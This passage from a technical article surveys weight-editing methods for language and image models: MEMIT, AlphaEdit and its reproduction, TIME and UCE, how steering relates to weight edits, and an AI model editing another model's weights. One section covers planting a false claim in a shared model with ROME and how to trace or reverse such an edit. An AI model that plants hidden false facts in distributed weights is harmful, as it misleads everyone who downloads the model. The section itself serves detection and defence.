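MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, since smaller changes to each matrix should do less damage. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, it edits layers 3 to 8. It first finds the change to the residual stream at layer 8 that would produce the new answer. It then edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of that change, reruns the model and measures what is still missing. Layer 4 supplies a fifth of the remainder, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest.

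In the original tests on GPT-J, ROME's scores began to fall at 32 edits. After 10,000 CounterFact edits, MEMIT got 98.9 per cent of the comparisons right on the edited prompts, 88.6 per cent on paraphrases and 73.7 per cent on neighbouring facts, where the unedited model got 83.5 per cent. ROME got about 50 per cent on all three, no better than guessing. With few edits, though, ROME did better than MEMIT on paraphrases, probably because it requires the edited weights to produce the new value exactly.

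Fine-tuning scored 99.4 per cent on the edited prompts in the same test, but the model could no longer write usable text. The score measures only whether the model ranks the new answer above the old one, such as "Paris" above "Seattle".

### Staying away from preserved facts

MEMIT inserted those 10,000 facts in one batch, but maintainers need to correct a model as errors come up. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) used MEMIT to edit GPT-J one fact at a time from a set of 2,000. Scores on neighbouring facts declined steadily, and the model forgot some of its earlier edits, though just over a third as many as with ROME. Each update slightly changes the outputs for other keys, and these changes accumulate.

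Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to prevent this by allowing only updates that don't affect a chosen set of preserved keys. They collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix $K_0$ and find the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^{\top}$. An eigenvector with eigenvalue zero is a direction that none of the preserved keys uses. If these eigenvectors form the columns of $\hat U$, then $P=\hat U\hat U^{\top}$ projects onto the unused directions, and $PK_0=0$. For any update of the form $\Delta P$,

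$$(W+\Delta P)K_0=WK_0$$

so the layer's output for every preserved key stays the same, however large the update. The update itself is

$$\Delta P=RK_1^{\top}P\left(K_pK_p^{\top}P+K_1K_1^{\top}P+I\right)^{-1}$$

where $K_p$ contains the keys of earlier edits. It discourages the new edit from disturbing them.

In two dimensions, if every preserved key is a multiple of $(1,1)$, an update along $(1,-1)$ does not change the layer's output for any of them. If $(1,0)$ is also a preserved key, the two directions span the plane, and any edit would change the output for at least one preserved key. The same would happen in a real layer, where eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues treat every direction with an eigenvalue up to 0.01 as unused. The guarantee is therefore approximate, and it applies only to the sampled keys.

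The main test applied 2,000 CounterFact edits, 100 at a time. On Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, AlphaEdit scored 98.9 per cent on the edited prompts and MEMIT 65.7 per cent. On GPT-J, MEMIT almost matched AlphaEdit, with 98.6 per cent against 99.8. Despite its guarantee, AlphaEdit damaged neighbouring facts. On Llama 3, the score for these facts fell from 89.5 per cent before editing to 67.9 with AlphaEdit and 51.6 with MEMIT. Preserving the outputs for a sample of keys therefore doesn't preserve every fact that people care about.

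### After thousands of edits

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran these tests with the released code and extended them to 10,000 edits. Their scores at 2,000 edits closely matched the original ones for edited prompts, paraphrases and neighbouring facts. The table shows how often their edited models preferred the new answer on the edited prompts.

| | Unedited | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
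|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 11.2% | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 7.8% | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | 22.1% | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 15.7% | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

By 5,000 edits, all four models were close to guessing, possibly because the edits had left no unused directions, though Suresh and Hariharan didn't establish this. GPT-J's recovery at 10,000 edits is odd, since there is no obvious reason why 5,000 more edits should repair a model. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation.

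Editing also damaged abilities unrelated to the edited facts. Llama 3's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, it fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. Its score on XSTest, which checks that a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones that sound unsafe, dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits. Fang and colleagues had found general abilities stable up to 3,000 edits, and the new results broadly agree, since the declines began later.

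Suresh and Hariharan found that the models' text was already incoherent after 2,000 edits. They traced part of the problem to the released code, which can mishandle prompts of different lengths. Replacing that code brought the unedited models' scores closer to the published values, but the edited models' text stayed incoherent. Either the code has another fault or the edits damage writing in a way that the probability comparisons don't detect. Fang and colleagues had reported fluent text for the same settings. Until someone resolves this conflict, a score of 99 per cent on CounterFact is weak evidence that an edited model is usable.

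AlphaEdit doesn't work on every model. It scored 99.8 per cent on Qwen2.5, but only 48.9 on Phi-3 and 45.3 on Gemma 2. Gemma 2 normalizes the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, which changes the edited value, and Suresh and Hariharan suspect that this breaks the method. They suspect that Phi-3's combined weight matrices cause the problem there. But the unedited Phi-3 already scored 46.4 per cent, while most of the other unedited models scored between 8 and 22, so the test may not have worked on Phi-3.

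A single edit can also do noticeable harm. In *Rank-One Editing of Encoder-Decoder Models*, Raunak and Menezes (2022) applied the update of Bau and colleagues to an English-to-German translation model. One edit fixed a sentence that the model had translated into nonsense. Another targeted a pattern of errors learned from bad training data and corrected it in all ten test sentences, but lowered the model's BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, from 32.9 to 17.4. Randomly setting parts of the update to zero kept the score at 29.8.

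Storing a new fact in one spare unit of an MLP layer may cause less damage than changing the layer's whole second matrix. The unit has its own row in the first matrix, which determines when it activates, and its own column in the second, which determines what it adds. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) used this method on a small model with the GPT-2 architecture, and the target word moved from rank 578 among the model's predictions to rank 1. The model's loss on other text rose by a quarter of one per cent. A rank-one update raised it forty times as much just to get the target into the top ten. It is unclear from this result how many such facts a model could hold, or whether the method would work as well in a large model.

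### Changing what a prompt means to an image model

In a text-to-image diffusion model, each cross-attention layer has two matrices that take the prompt's text vectors as input. The key projection produces the vectors used to score relevance, and the value projection produces the content that the layer adds to the image. "Key" and "value" have a different sense in editing, where each of the two matrices is a memory whose key is a text vector and whose value is the matrix's output.

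*Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced TIME, a method for editing the key and value projection matrices in a model's cross-attention layers. These matrices are convenient to edit because their outputs depend only on the prompt. For a given prompt, the outputs are the same for every image and at every denoising step, so one calculation covers the whole process.

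The user supplies a source prompt, such as "a horse", and a destination prompt, such as "a horse wearing a hat". The text encoder mixes information between words, so the vector for "horse" in the destination prompt already carries something of the hat. Let $c_i$ be the text vectors of the source prompt and $c_i^*$ the corresponding vectors of the destination prompt. For each matrix, TIME's objective has the form

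$$\min_{W_1}\;\sum_i\lVert W_1c_i-W_0c_i^*\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W_1-W_0\rVert_F^2$$

The first term makes "horse" produce what "horse" in "a horse wearing a hat" used to produce. The second is the sum of the squared changes to the matrix's entries. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$W_1=W_0+W_0\sum_i(c_i^*-c_i)\,c_i^{\top}\Big(\lambda I+\sum_i c_ic_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

Bau and colleagues required the edit to produce the new value exactly, but TIME allows the output to fall short of its target. With a single text vector of length one, the output moves only $1/(1+\lambda)$ of the way there.

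Bau and colleagues kept the layer's outputs for stored keys as close as possible to the originals, which is why their update needs $C$. TIME instead keeps the matrix's entries close to the originals, so $\lambda I$ replaces $C$ and the formula contains no information about the text vectors that other prompts use. For one vector, the row direction is $c$ itself, as in the naive update from the two-key example. If the vectors for "pony" and "horse" overlap, an edit that puts hats on horses will also put them on ponies.

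*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) reduces this problem by letting the user list concepts to preserve. *Empty SPACE* (2026) describes the objective as having three terms, one for the edits $E$, one for the preserved concepts $P$ and one that helps with preservation and guarantees that the solution exists. In the same notation as before, they are

$$\sum_{i\in E}\lVert W_1c_i-W_0c_i^*\rVert^2+\sum_{j\in P}\lVert W_1c_j-W_0c_j\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W_1-W_0\rVert_F^2$$

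The solution is TIME's formula with $\sum_{j\in P}c_jc_j^{\top}$ added inside the inverse. It is also MEMIT's formula, with the list of preserved concepts replacing the Wikipedia sample. Listing "pony" protects ponies, but an unlisted concept gets only the general protection of the last term. Without that term, the matrix would have no inverse, because a short list of concepts can't cover every direction in the space of text vectors.

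An edit with Unified Concept Editing takes less than a minute. Redirecting a concept to a neutral one erases it, although the erased concept may still be recoverable by other routes. The method is still used as a baseline in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), which includes it because it needs no retraining and works in any model with linear cross-attention projections. A later method, MACE, can erase up to 100 concepts at once but requires training a separate LoRA for each one.

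### The trace an edit leaves

Someone could use ROME to plant a false claim in a model and share the model online. People who download it wouldn't know which fact to check. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* whether the weights alone reveal the edit.

To identify the planted answer, they made hundreds of their own edits. For each one, they put the edited matrix into the model and fed it the same five meaningless tokens. They then trained other weights in one layer until the model responded with the planted answer. On new ROME edits, the trained GPT-2 XL named the planted answer 99.4 per cent of the time, Llama 3 96.5 per cent and Qwen2.5 91.2 per cent. The method did nearly as well on kinds of facts absent from training.

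This is less useful in practice than it looks from the numbers, because making the training edits requires a clean copy of the model, and anyone who has one can compare the two sets of weights.

Reversing an edit needs no clean copy. Youssef and colleagues take the singular value decomposition of the edited matrix, which writes it as a sum of rank-one matrices ordered by size, and delete the $k$ largest:

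$$W'=\sum_{i}\sigma_iu_iv_i^{\top}\;\rightarrow\;\sum_{i>k}\sigma_iu_iv_i^{\top}$$

ROME's update is itself a rank-one matrix, and it tends to be among the largest terms because it must be strong enough to override the model's original output. In GPT-2 XL, the rows of the largest term pointed in almost the same direction as the update, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. In Llama 3, the cosine similarity was 0.20, and the edit was spread over several terms.

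A reversal counted as successful if the model's next token matched the unedited model's. The best success rates, with up to 15 terms deleted, were 94.5 per cent for GPT-2 XL, about 80 per cent for GPT-J and Llama 3, and 62.9 per cent for Qwen2.5. Removing the false answer was easier than restoring the original. In Llama 3 with 15 terms deleted, the false answer remained in only 6.5 per cent of cases, while the original returned in 80 per cent. The deletion didn't appear to do further harm, since the reversed Llama 3 models did as well as the edited ones on six language tasks.

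The same procedure can show that a matrix has been tampered with. Youssef and colleagues deleted 0 to 15 terms and counted how many different continuations the model gave to ordinary Wikipedia text. For GPT-J, the average was 1.37 with the original weights and 2.46 with edited ones. The averages were closer for Llama 3, at 1.36 and 1.84.

MEMIT edits are harder to undo. At best, reversal succeeded for 54.9 per cent of edits in Qwen2.5 and 74.8 per cent in Mistral, another language model. AlphaEdit edits are even harder to trace. The tracing method identified the planted answer less than 3 per cent of the time. Reversal still succeeded for 81 per cent of edits in GPT-2 XL and 64 per cent in Llama 3, but it required deleting 475 and 2,162 terms respectively. The check on language tasks covered only ROME edits with 15 terms deleted, so it provides little evidence that a model would still perform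 well on those tasks after losing 2,162.

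## When a weight edit and an activation edit are the same

ROME first searches for an activation that makes the model answer "Paris", then changes a weight matrix so that the layer returns that activation for the key in the edit. Overwriting the activation directly gives the same output for that key, but usually not for other inputs. Some activation edits, however, provably match a weight edit on every input.

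### Adding a constant vector

For a layer $y=Wx+b$, a steering vector that is always on is equivalent to a change of bias, because

$$(Wx+b)+\alpha v=Wx+(b+\alpha v)$$

The equation holds for every $x$, so later layers receive the same inputs either way, even if those layers are nonlinear. It also covers a vector added to the residual stream just after a layer. The stream is a sum, so adding the vector to it is the same as adding the vector to that layer's output.

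If the layer has no bias, the weight edit needs a change $\Delta W$ that satisfies $\Delta W x=\alpha v$ on every input. If one entry of $x$ always has the same nonzero value $c$, adding $\alpha v/c$ to the matching column of $W$ does this. Some channels of a small language model are nearly constant. If no entry or weighted sum of entries has a constant nonzero value, no change to $W$ can produce $\alpha v$ exactly on every input.

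Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, use the identity to describe steering and weight changes with one formula. Each method shifts the layer's output by

$$\Delta y=m\,(\Delta W x+\Delta b)$$

where $m$ is the strength. A steering vector supplies only $\Delta b$, and a LoRA normally supplies only $\Delta W$. Putting both terms in one formula doesn't make them interchangeable, because only the first contains $x$.

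### Shifting a latent code

The same argument works for a latent code $z$ that enters the generator through a linear map:

$$W(z+\alpha d)+b=Wz+(b+\alpha Wd)$$

Moving every code by $\alpha d$ therefore has the same effect as adding $\alpha Wd$ to the bias. In *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, Shen and Zhou (2020) noticed that $\alpha Wd$ is the same for every image. They concluded that they should be able to find the important directions from $W$ alone, and ranked directions by how much $W$ stretches them. Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues also ranked them this way.

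In StyleGAN, the identity holds for $\mathcal{W}$. As Karras and colleagues designed it, the image-making part of the network receives $w$ only through learned linear maps, one for each layer $l$:

$$s_l=A_lw+b_l$$

Here $s_l$ is the layer's style. Moving $w$ by $\alpha d$ has the same effect as adding $\alpha A_ld$ to each $b_l$. If a user moves $w$ for the first three layers only, as GANSpace allows, the equivalent weight edit changes only those layers' biases. A smile edit in $\mathcal{W}$ could therefore be made permanent by changing the generator's biases, with no change to the codes.

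Shifts in $\mathcal{Z}$ are different because StyleGAN rescales $z$ to a fixed length before passing it to the mapping network. Without that rescaling, shifting $z$ would be equivalent to changing the bias of the network's first layer. Suppose the fixed length is 1 and the shift is $(1,0)$. The code $(1,0)$ becomes $(2,0)$, which rescales to $(1,0)$, so nothing changes. The code $(0,1)$ becomes $(1,1)$, which rescales to about $(0.71,0.71)$. No single bias change can leave the first code unchanged and also move the second.

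A bias change also may not match any shift of $w$, because a shift in $\mathcal{W}$ has only 512 adjustable numbers, while StyleGAN2 has about 6,000 style numbers. In *StyleDomain*, Alanov, Titov and colleagues (2022) trained a constant offset for each style number, which is equivalent to changing the biases $b_l$ freely. They used these offsets to turn a generator of realistic faces into a generator of stylized ones, and compared this method with training all 30.3 million weights.

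For styles specified by a text description, the offset and full training did about equally well. The offset scored 0.309 for quality on faces in the manner of the painter Botero, against 0.312 for full training, and 0.193 on sketches, against 0.208. For two styles taken from a single picture, the offset scored lower, at 0.627 against 0.713 and 0.672 against 0.760, though its images were more varied. A constant change can therefore take a generator well outside its usual range of images, but to turn human faces into dogs or cats, Alanov and colleagues also had to train the style maps' matrices and a block of convolutional weights.

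### Removing a direction

Suppose an experimenter wants a layer's output to have no component along $u$, a vector of length one. The component is $u^{\top}y$, and subtracting it gives

$$y-u(u^{\top}y)=(I-uu^{\top})(Wx+b)=(I-uu^{\top})Wx+(I-uu^{\top})b$$

Replacing $W$ with $(I-uu^{\top})W$ and $b$ with $(I-uu^{\top})b$ gives the same result. The change to the matrix is $-u(u^{\top}W)$, a rank-one update. Here the size of the shift does depend on the input, because the edit removes the output's component along $u$. With $u=(0,1)$, the output $(3,5)$ loses 5 from its second entry, while $(3,1)$ loses only 1.

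Replacing $W$ with $W(I-uu^{\top})$ removes the direction from the layer's input instead. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) gives both versions for any number of directions at once.

Editing one layer doesn't clear $u$ from a language model's residual stream, because other parts of the model also add to it. *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering* (2024) lists the matrices that need editing: the token embedding, the positional embedding if there is one, every attention output matrix and every MLP output matrix. Any biases added at those points must be edited too.

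Editing all of them is exactly equivalent to removing $u$ from the stream after every addition. Write $P$ for $I-uu^{\top}$, and suppose the stream $r$ already has no component along $u$, so that $Pr=r$. A layer then adds its output $o$. Removing $u$ from the sum gives

$$P(r+o)=r+Po$$

and $r+Po$ is what the stream would contain if the layer had edited weights. With an edited embedding, the stream starts with no component along $u$, and each layer keeps it that way. Both versions of the model feed the same vector into every layer, so nonlinearities don't affect the argument.

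The weight edit and the activation edit are no longer equivalent when normalization comes between the edited weights and the activations. Gemma 2, for example, normalizes and rescales each layer's output. Removing $u$ before that step changes the length that the normalization divides by, and the rescaling can bring some of $u$ back.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed one direction from the stream at all 80 layers of a language model, because later layers can restore a direction removed at only one layer. The associated behaviour fell from 21 of 50 answers to 9, and from 23 to 5 when the training and test questions were swapped. Removing a random direction changed the wording of more than 40 of the 50 answers but left the behaviour in place.

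These identities don't predict what happens later in the network. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) points out that the formula for what an edited component stops adding is exact, but that the other components behaving as before is only an assumption. Later layers may compensate for the missing direction, and they would do so in the same way whether the experimenter edited the weights or the activations.

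### Which activation edits fit into the weights

The cases so far all have the form $y\rightarrow My+c$, where the matrix $M$ and the vector $c$ are fixed. Any such edit fits into the layer before it:

$$M(Wx+b)+c=(MW)x+(Mb+c)$$

| Edit while the model runs | New matrix | New bias |
|---|---|---|
| Add $\alpha v$ to the output | $W$ | $b+\alpha v$ |
| Add $\alpha d$ to the input | $W$ | $b+\alpha Wd$ |
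| Remove $u$ from the output | $(I-uu^{\top})W$ | $(I-uu^{\top})b$ |
| Apply $My+c$ to the output | $MW$ | $Mb+c$ |

Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, use the last row to get steering that adapts to the input at no extra cost. They train a classifier that scores an activation for a concept such as truthfulness, then move the activation in the direction that raises the score fastest. With a quadratic score $y^{\top}Qy+q^{\top}y+k$, where $Q$ is symmetric, the edit is

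$$y\rightarrow y+\alpha(2Qy+q)$$

This has the required form, with $M=I+2\alpha Q$ and $c=\alpha q$. They also prove that a smooth score leads to an edit of this form only if it is quadratic or simpler, so steering with a more complicated score has to run separately each time.

To test whether adapting to the input mattered, they replaced the varying shift with its average over the training examples. Llama 2's combined score for truthful and informative answers fell from 20.4 to 13.5 per cent on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its multiple-choice score fell only from 35.4 to 33.7, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. A difference-of-means vector, which is also constant, scored 18.8 on the combined measure. The averaged shift was therefore a poor choice of constant vector, and the drop from 20.4 to 13.5 probably overstates the benefit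 of adapting.

The skip connection limits this method. If $r$ is the residual stream entering a layer and $o$ is the layer's output, applying $M$ to the stream after the layer gives $Mr+Mo$. The editor can fold $M$ into the weights that produced $o$, but no weight matrix acts on $r$ at that point. Adding a constant avoids the problem because $M$ is then the identity matrix. Removing a direction everywhere also avoids it, because $r$ no longer contains that direction and so $Mr=r$. Zhu and Khalili conclude that, in general, an edit to the stream has to be applied while the model runs.

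### Where a constant vector fails

Changing a matrix by $\Delta W$ shifts the layer's output by $\Delta Wx$. The earlier example with two keys produced the update

$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

It has the following effect on three inputs:

| Input | Shift in the output |
|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | $(0,2)$ |
| $(1,1)$ | $(0,0)$ |
| $(0,1)$ | $(0,-2)$ |

The constant vector that minimizes total squared error is the average of the shifts, which is $(0,0)$. So no steering vector approximates this edit better than adding nothing, even though the edit changes two of the three outputs.

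For a larger set of inputs with mean $\bar x$, the best constant vector is $\Delta W\bar x$, and the remaining error for each input is $\Delta W(x-\bar x)$. A constant vector therefore approximates a weight edit well when the inputs hardly vary in the directions that $\Delta W$ responds to. A useful edit often needs inputs that do vary in those directions, because it should change, for example, horses' heads but not the sky.

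An activation edit can do better if it depends on $x$. Code that computes $\Delta Wx$ and adds it to the layer's output reproduces the weight edit exactly, for any $\Delta W$. But the code needs the layer's input, because the output may not contain enough information to compute $\Delta Wx$. For example, if $W=(1\;\;1)$, the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ both give 1. Adding $\Delta W=(1\;\;{-1})$ to $W$ changes the outputs to 2 and 0. An activation edit that receives only the original output gets 1 in both cases, so it cannot match both new outputs.

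This matters in a transformer, where the last matrix of an MLP usually turns a long vector into a shorter one. Many different inputs therefore give the same output, and an edit such as ROME's can make their outputs differ.

### Steering a gated MLP

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, asked how closely steering can imitate fine-tuning in current language models. Most of these have gated MLPs, with three matrices instead of two:

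$$\mathrm{GLU}(h)=W_dm,\qquad m=\phi(W_gh)\odot(W_uh)$$

The gate $\phi(W_gh)$ scales each entry of $W_uh$, and $W_d$ turns the result into the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. ROME and its successors edit $W_d$.

The researchers compared a small change $\Delta h$ to the MLP's input with small changes to its three matrices, ignoring products of small changes. Let $g=\phi(W_gh)$ and $s=\phi'(W_gh)\odot(W_uh)$, where $\phi'$ is the slope of $\phi$. Steering before the MLP changes its output by about

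$$W_d\big[s\odot(W_g\Delta h)+g\odot(W_u\Delta h)\big]$$

and fine-tuning changes it by about

$$\Delta W_d\,m+W_d\big[s\odot(\Delta W_g\,h)+g\odot(\Delta W_u\,h)\big]$$

The bracketed terms match only in form, since one $\Delta h$ has to stand in for changes to two matrices. The steering formula has no counterpart to $\Delta W_d\,m$, so Adila and colleagues recommend steering after the MLP, where the edit can add to the output directly. The comparison also no longer holds when the changes are large.

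They next asked whether to steer before or after the skip connection adds the block's input back. For a constant vector, the position makes no difference because the order of addition doesn't matter. But they trained an adapter that computes the shift from the activation it receives, so its position determines what information it has. In one Llama model, the MLP's output was only 40 to 70 per cent as large as the whole block's output. They put the adapter after the skip connection, where it receives both the MLP's output and the block's input.

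Write the block as $x+W_2F(x)$, where $F$ stands for everything in the MLP before its last matrix. Changing that matrix gives

$$x+(W_2+\delta W)F(x)$$

and steering after the block with a linear adapter $S$ gives

$$(I+S)\big(x+W_2F(x)\big)$$

The weight change can't alter the first term of $x + W_2F(x)$, while the adapter has to treat both terms alike. For example, in one dimension with $F(x)=\max(0,x)$ and $W_2=1$, the block's output has slope 1 for negative $x$ and slope 2 for positive $x$.

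| | Slope for negative $x$ | Slope for positive $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original block | 1 | 2 |
| New weight $a$ | 1 | $1+a$ |
| Steering by a factor $t$ | $t$ | $2t$ |
| Both | $t$ | $t(1+a)$ |

Suppose the target is the absolute value of $x$, which has slope $-1$ for negative $x$ and 1 for positive $x$. A new weight alone can't change the slope for negative $x$. Steering alone always makes the slope for positive $x$ twice the slope for negative $x$. Using both, with $t=-1$ and $a=-2$, gives the target exactly.

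More generally, the combination can produce $Ax+BF(x)$ for any matrix $B$ and any invertible $A$, by setting $I+S=A$ and $W_2+\delta W=A^{-1}B$. (The published proof has $(A-I)^{-1}$ instead of $A^{-1}$, apparently by mistake.) This assumes $F$ is fixed, so fine-tuning that also changes the earlier matrices in the MLP, or other layers, may avoid the restriction.

Adila and colleagues tested the adapter on six reasoning and reading benchmarks. The table shows the average difference from full fine-tuning, in percentage points.

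| | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | Qwen 3, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | −2.2 | −1.7 | +0.8 |
| Adapter after each block, rank 8 | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Adapter after each block, rank 1 | −2.8 | −1.5 | −2.4 |
| Constant vector | −2.6 | −4.7 | −3.4 |

The rank-8 adapter came within a point of full fine-tuning while training only 0.04 per cent as many parameters. It beat LoRA on the two small models but not on Qwen. Some of the benchmarks are weak tests of the method. For example, no version of Gemma scored above 52 per cent on Winogrande, where guessing gives 50 per cent.

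The constant vector could also be written as a set of bias changes, so the last row describes a weight edit as much as steering. The vector did worse than the rank-8 adapter on every model. This may be partly because it has fewer trainable parameters, since the rank-1 adapter depends on the input, as the rank-8 adapter does, but did no better than the constant vector on Llama.

The argument about the skip connection implies that combining LoRA with the adapter should help. At first it mostly didn't, because the two tended to learn the same directions early in training. The researchers then made the adapter's output orthogonal to LoRA's. Across three models and three benchmarks, the combination was the best method in three of nine cases, tied for best in two, and did worse than LoRA or full fine-tuning in four. Its largest lead over the best single method was 0.6 points, on arithmetic with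 Gemma. So the two kinds of change can express different functions, but combining them helped little on these tasks.

### Turning a prompt into weights

A prompt also changes activations without changing the weights. If a user types "Multiply the numbers:" before "3, 4, 7", attention layers carry information from the instruction to the later tokens. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) works out which weight change would have had the same effect without the instruction.

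Let $a$ be the vector that enters the MLP at one token when the instruction is missing, and $a+\delta$ the vector when it is present. The MLP's first matrix $W$ should give the same result in both cases, which requires

$$(W+\Delta W)a=W(a+\delta)$$

or $\Delta Wa=W\delta$. The smallest change that satisfies this is

$$\Delta W=\frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

This is the rank-one update of Bau and colleagues with the identity matrix in place of $C$. The skip connection also carries $\delta$ around the MLP, so the block's output bias has to change by $\delta$. The only condition is that $a$ isn't zero. When Dherin and colleagues made these changes in every block of a ten-layer transformer, the outputs matched those with the prompt to within about a millionth. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the result to gated MLPs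 like Gemma's, as long as no entry of the vector $m$ is zero.

The result doesn't establish that a model learns from its prompt by adjusting its weights. The algebra holds for any prompt and any weights, including random ones, and Dherin and colleagues say that the model never performs the update. Both $a$ and $\delta$ also differ from token to token, so each token needs its own $\Delta W$, and in general no single stored change reproduces the prompt's effect exactly.

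Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, look for the best single change instead. They collect $a_i$ and $\delta_i$ for many tokens, with and without the instruction. Their bias change is the average shift, and their matrix change is a least-squares fit:

$$\Delta b=\frac1n\sum_i\delta_i,\qquad \Delta W=\Big(\sum_iW\delta_ia_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_ia_ia_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

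The first formula gives the same vector as Contrastive Activation Addition when the two sets of texts differ only in the instruction. The average is therefore the best constant least-squares approximation to the prompt's effect at that layer. As with $C$, the inverse in the second formula exists only if the vectors $a_i$ vary in every direction or the editor adds a small penalty on the size of $\Delta W$.

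Using the three inputs from the counterexample, let $W$ be the identity and suppose an instruction shifts $(1,0)$ by $(0,2)$, leaves $(1,1)$ unchanged and shifts $(0,1)$ by $(0,-2)$. The average shift is zero, but the least-squares fit recovers the matrix with rows $(0,0)$ and $(2,-2)$, which reproduces all three shifts.

Mazzawi and colleagues tested this on a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, measuring the remaining difference at each layer as they went through the model. Gemma has no bias at the MLP's output, so they approximated the bias change with a further least-squares change to $W_d$. The table compares the original model, which received the instruction, with the edited model, which didn't.

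| Task | Original model with instruction | Edited model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply three single-digit numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Translate a French word | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Name a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Look up one of 32 invented entries | 100% | 91% |
| Toxic outputs when rewriting toxic sentences (lower is better) | 6.7% | 6.2% |

Ten examples were enough for the multiplication and translation edits. For the edit that stored invented entries, accuracy fell from 91 to 42.7 per cent when the test questions were worded in a different form from those used to compute the edit. When the entries are in the prompt, attention can look up the one needed for each question, but the stored matrix only fits the activations in the sample. The tests also don't cover unrelated requests, which matter here because a user can't leave out the edit as they could an instruction in the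 prompt.

### Two separate distinctions

The terms "steering" and "weight editing" combine two differences, whether the shift is the same for every input and whether it lasts.

| | Temporary | Stored in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Same shift for every input | Steering vector | Changed bias |
| Shift depends on the input | Prompt, or an adapter that someone can switch off | Changed weight matrix |

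Storing a change in the weights need not alter any of the model's outputs compared with applying the same change to its activations, as long as the activation edit is always on and the weights can hold the change exactly. Switching to a different kind of change, such as from a fixed shift to one that varies with the input, alters which functions the model can compute. If a weight edit beats a steering vector in an experiment, the reason may be that its shift varies with the input, and storing the change in the weights may have contributed nothing. To test the effect of storage, an experimenter would have to compare a weight edit and an activation edit that make the same kind of change.

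## Whether an edit adds an ability or releases one

A model that scores higher on a test after a weight edit may have gained an ability, or it may have stopped failing at something it could already do. An edit *releases* an ability if the unedited model could already succeed under other sampling settings; otherwise, it *adds* one. For image generators, the similar question is whether the unedited model could already produce the edited picture from some latent code.

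Whether the unedited model could already produce an answer depends on how many attempts it gets. A language model picks each token at random, using the probabilities it computes, so with enough attempts it would eventually write almost any answer. A test therefore has to fix the number of attempts and the settings used for them.

### An edit made without gradients

Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, had one language model edit another. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra access to the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model, and asked it to improve the small model's mathematics. In weight-space programming, as they call this, a general-purpose language model reads a network's weights and writes changes to them directly, without gradient descent. Astra changed 131,072 weights, about 0.016 per cent of the total. Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for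 neural networks'*, gives the results:

| | Original model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (500 mathematics problems) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that reach the length limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

Finding the edit took 20.3 hours, including a 4.7-hour service outage. Astra ran Python 80 times to study the weights and could test the model on practice problems up to 50 times.

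The edit changes the output matrix $W$ of the MLP in layers 15 and 19. Each of its 3,584 columns is the vector that one neuron adds to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. Astra computed a direction $u$ of length one by comparing repetitive text with normal text, then changed 64 columns in each layer:

$$W'=W-6\,uu^{\top}W$$

Multiplying both sides by $u^{\top}$ gives $u^{\top}W'=-5\,u^{\top}W$. A neuron that wrote 0.2 along $u$ now writes −1, and its output at right angles to $u$ is unchanged. The factor of 6 reverses the edited columns' contribution along $u$, which offsets some of what the rest of the model writes in that direction, whereas a factor of 1 would only have removed that contribution.

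### Why ending the loops raises the score

In its thinking mode, Qwen3.5-0.8B writes out its reasoning before it answers. It usually gets stuck repeating phrases such as "Wait, let me reconsider" until it reaches the limit of 32,768 tokens. When this happens, it gives no answer, even if its reasoning had reached the right one thousands of tokens earlier.

Yang, Wang and Bai (2026), in *Steering Out of the Loop*, found that 98.6 per cent of the unedited model's finished answers on MATH-500 were correct. Its low score therefore comes almost entirely from failing to finish. Raising the limit to 81,920 tokens increased accuracy only from 9.4 to 9.6 per cent. The model probably finishes the easier problems, so the 98.6 per cent doesn't apply to the ones it leaves unfinished.

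### Testing the unedited model under other settings

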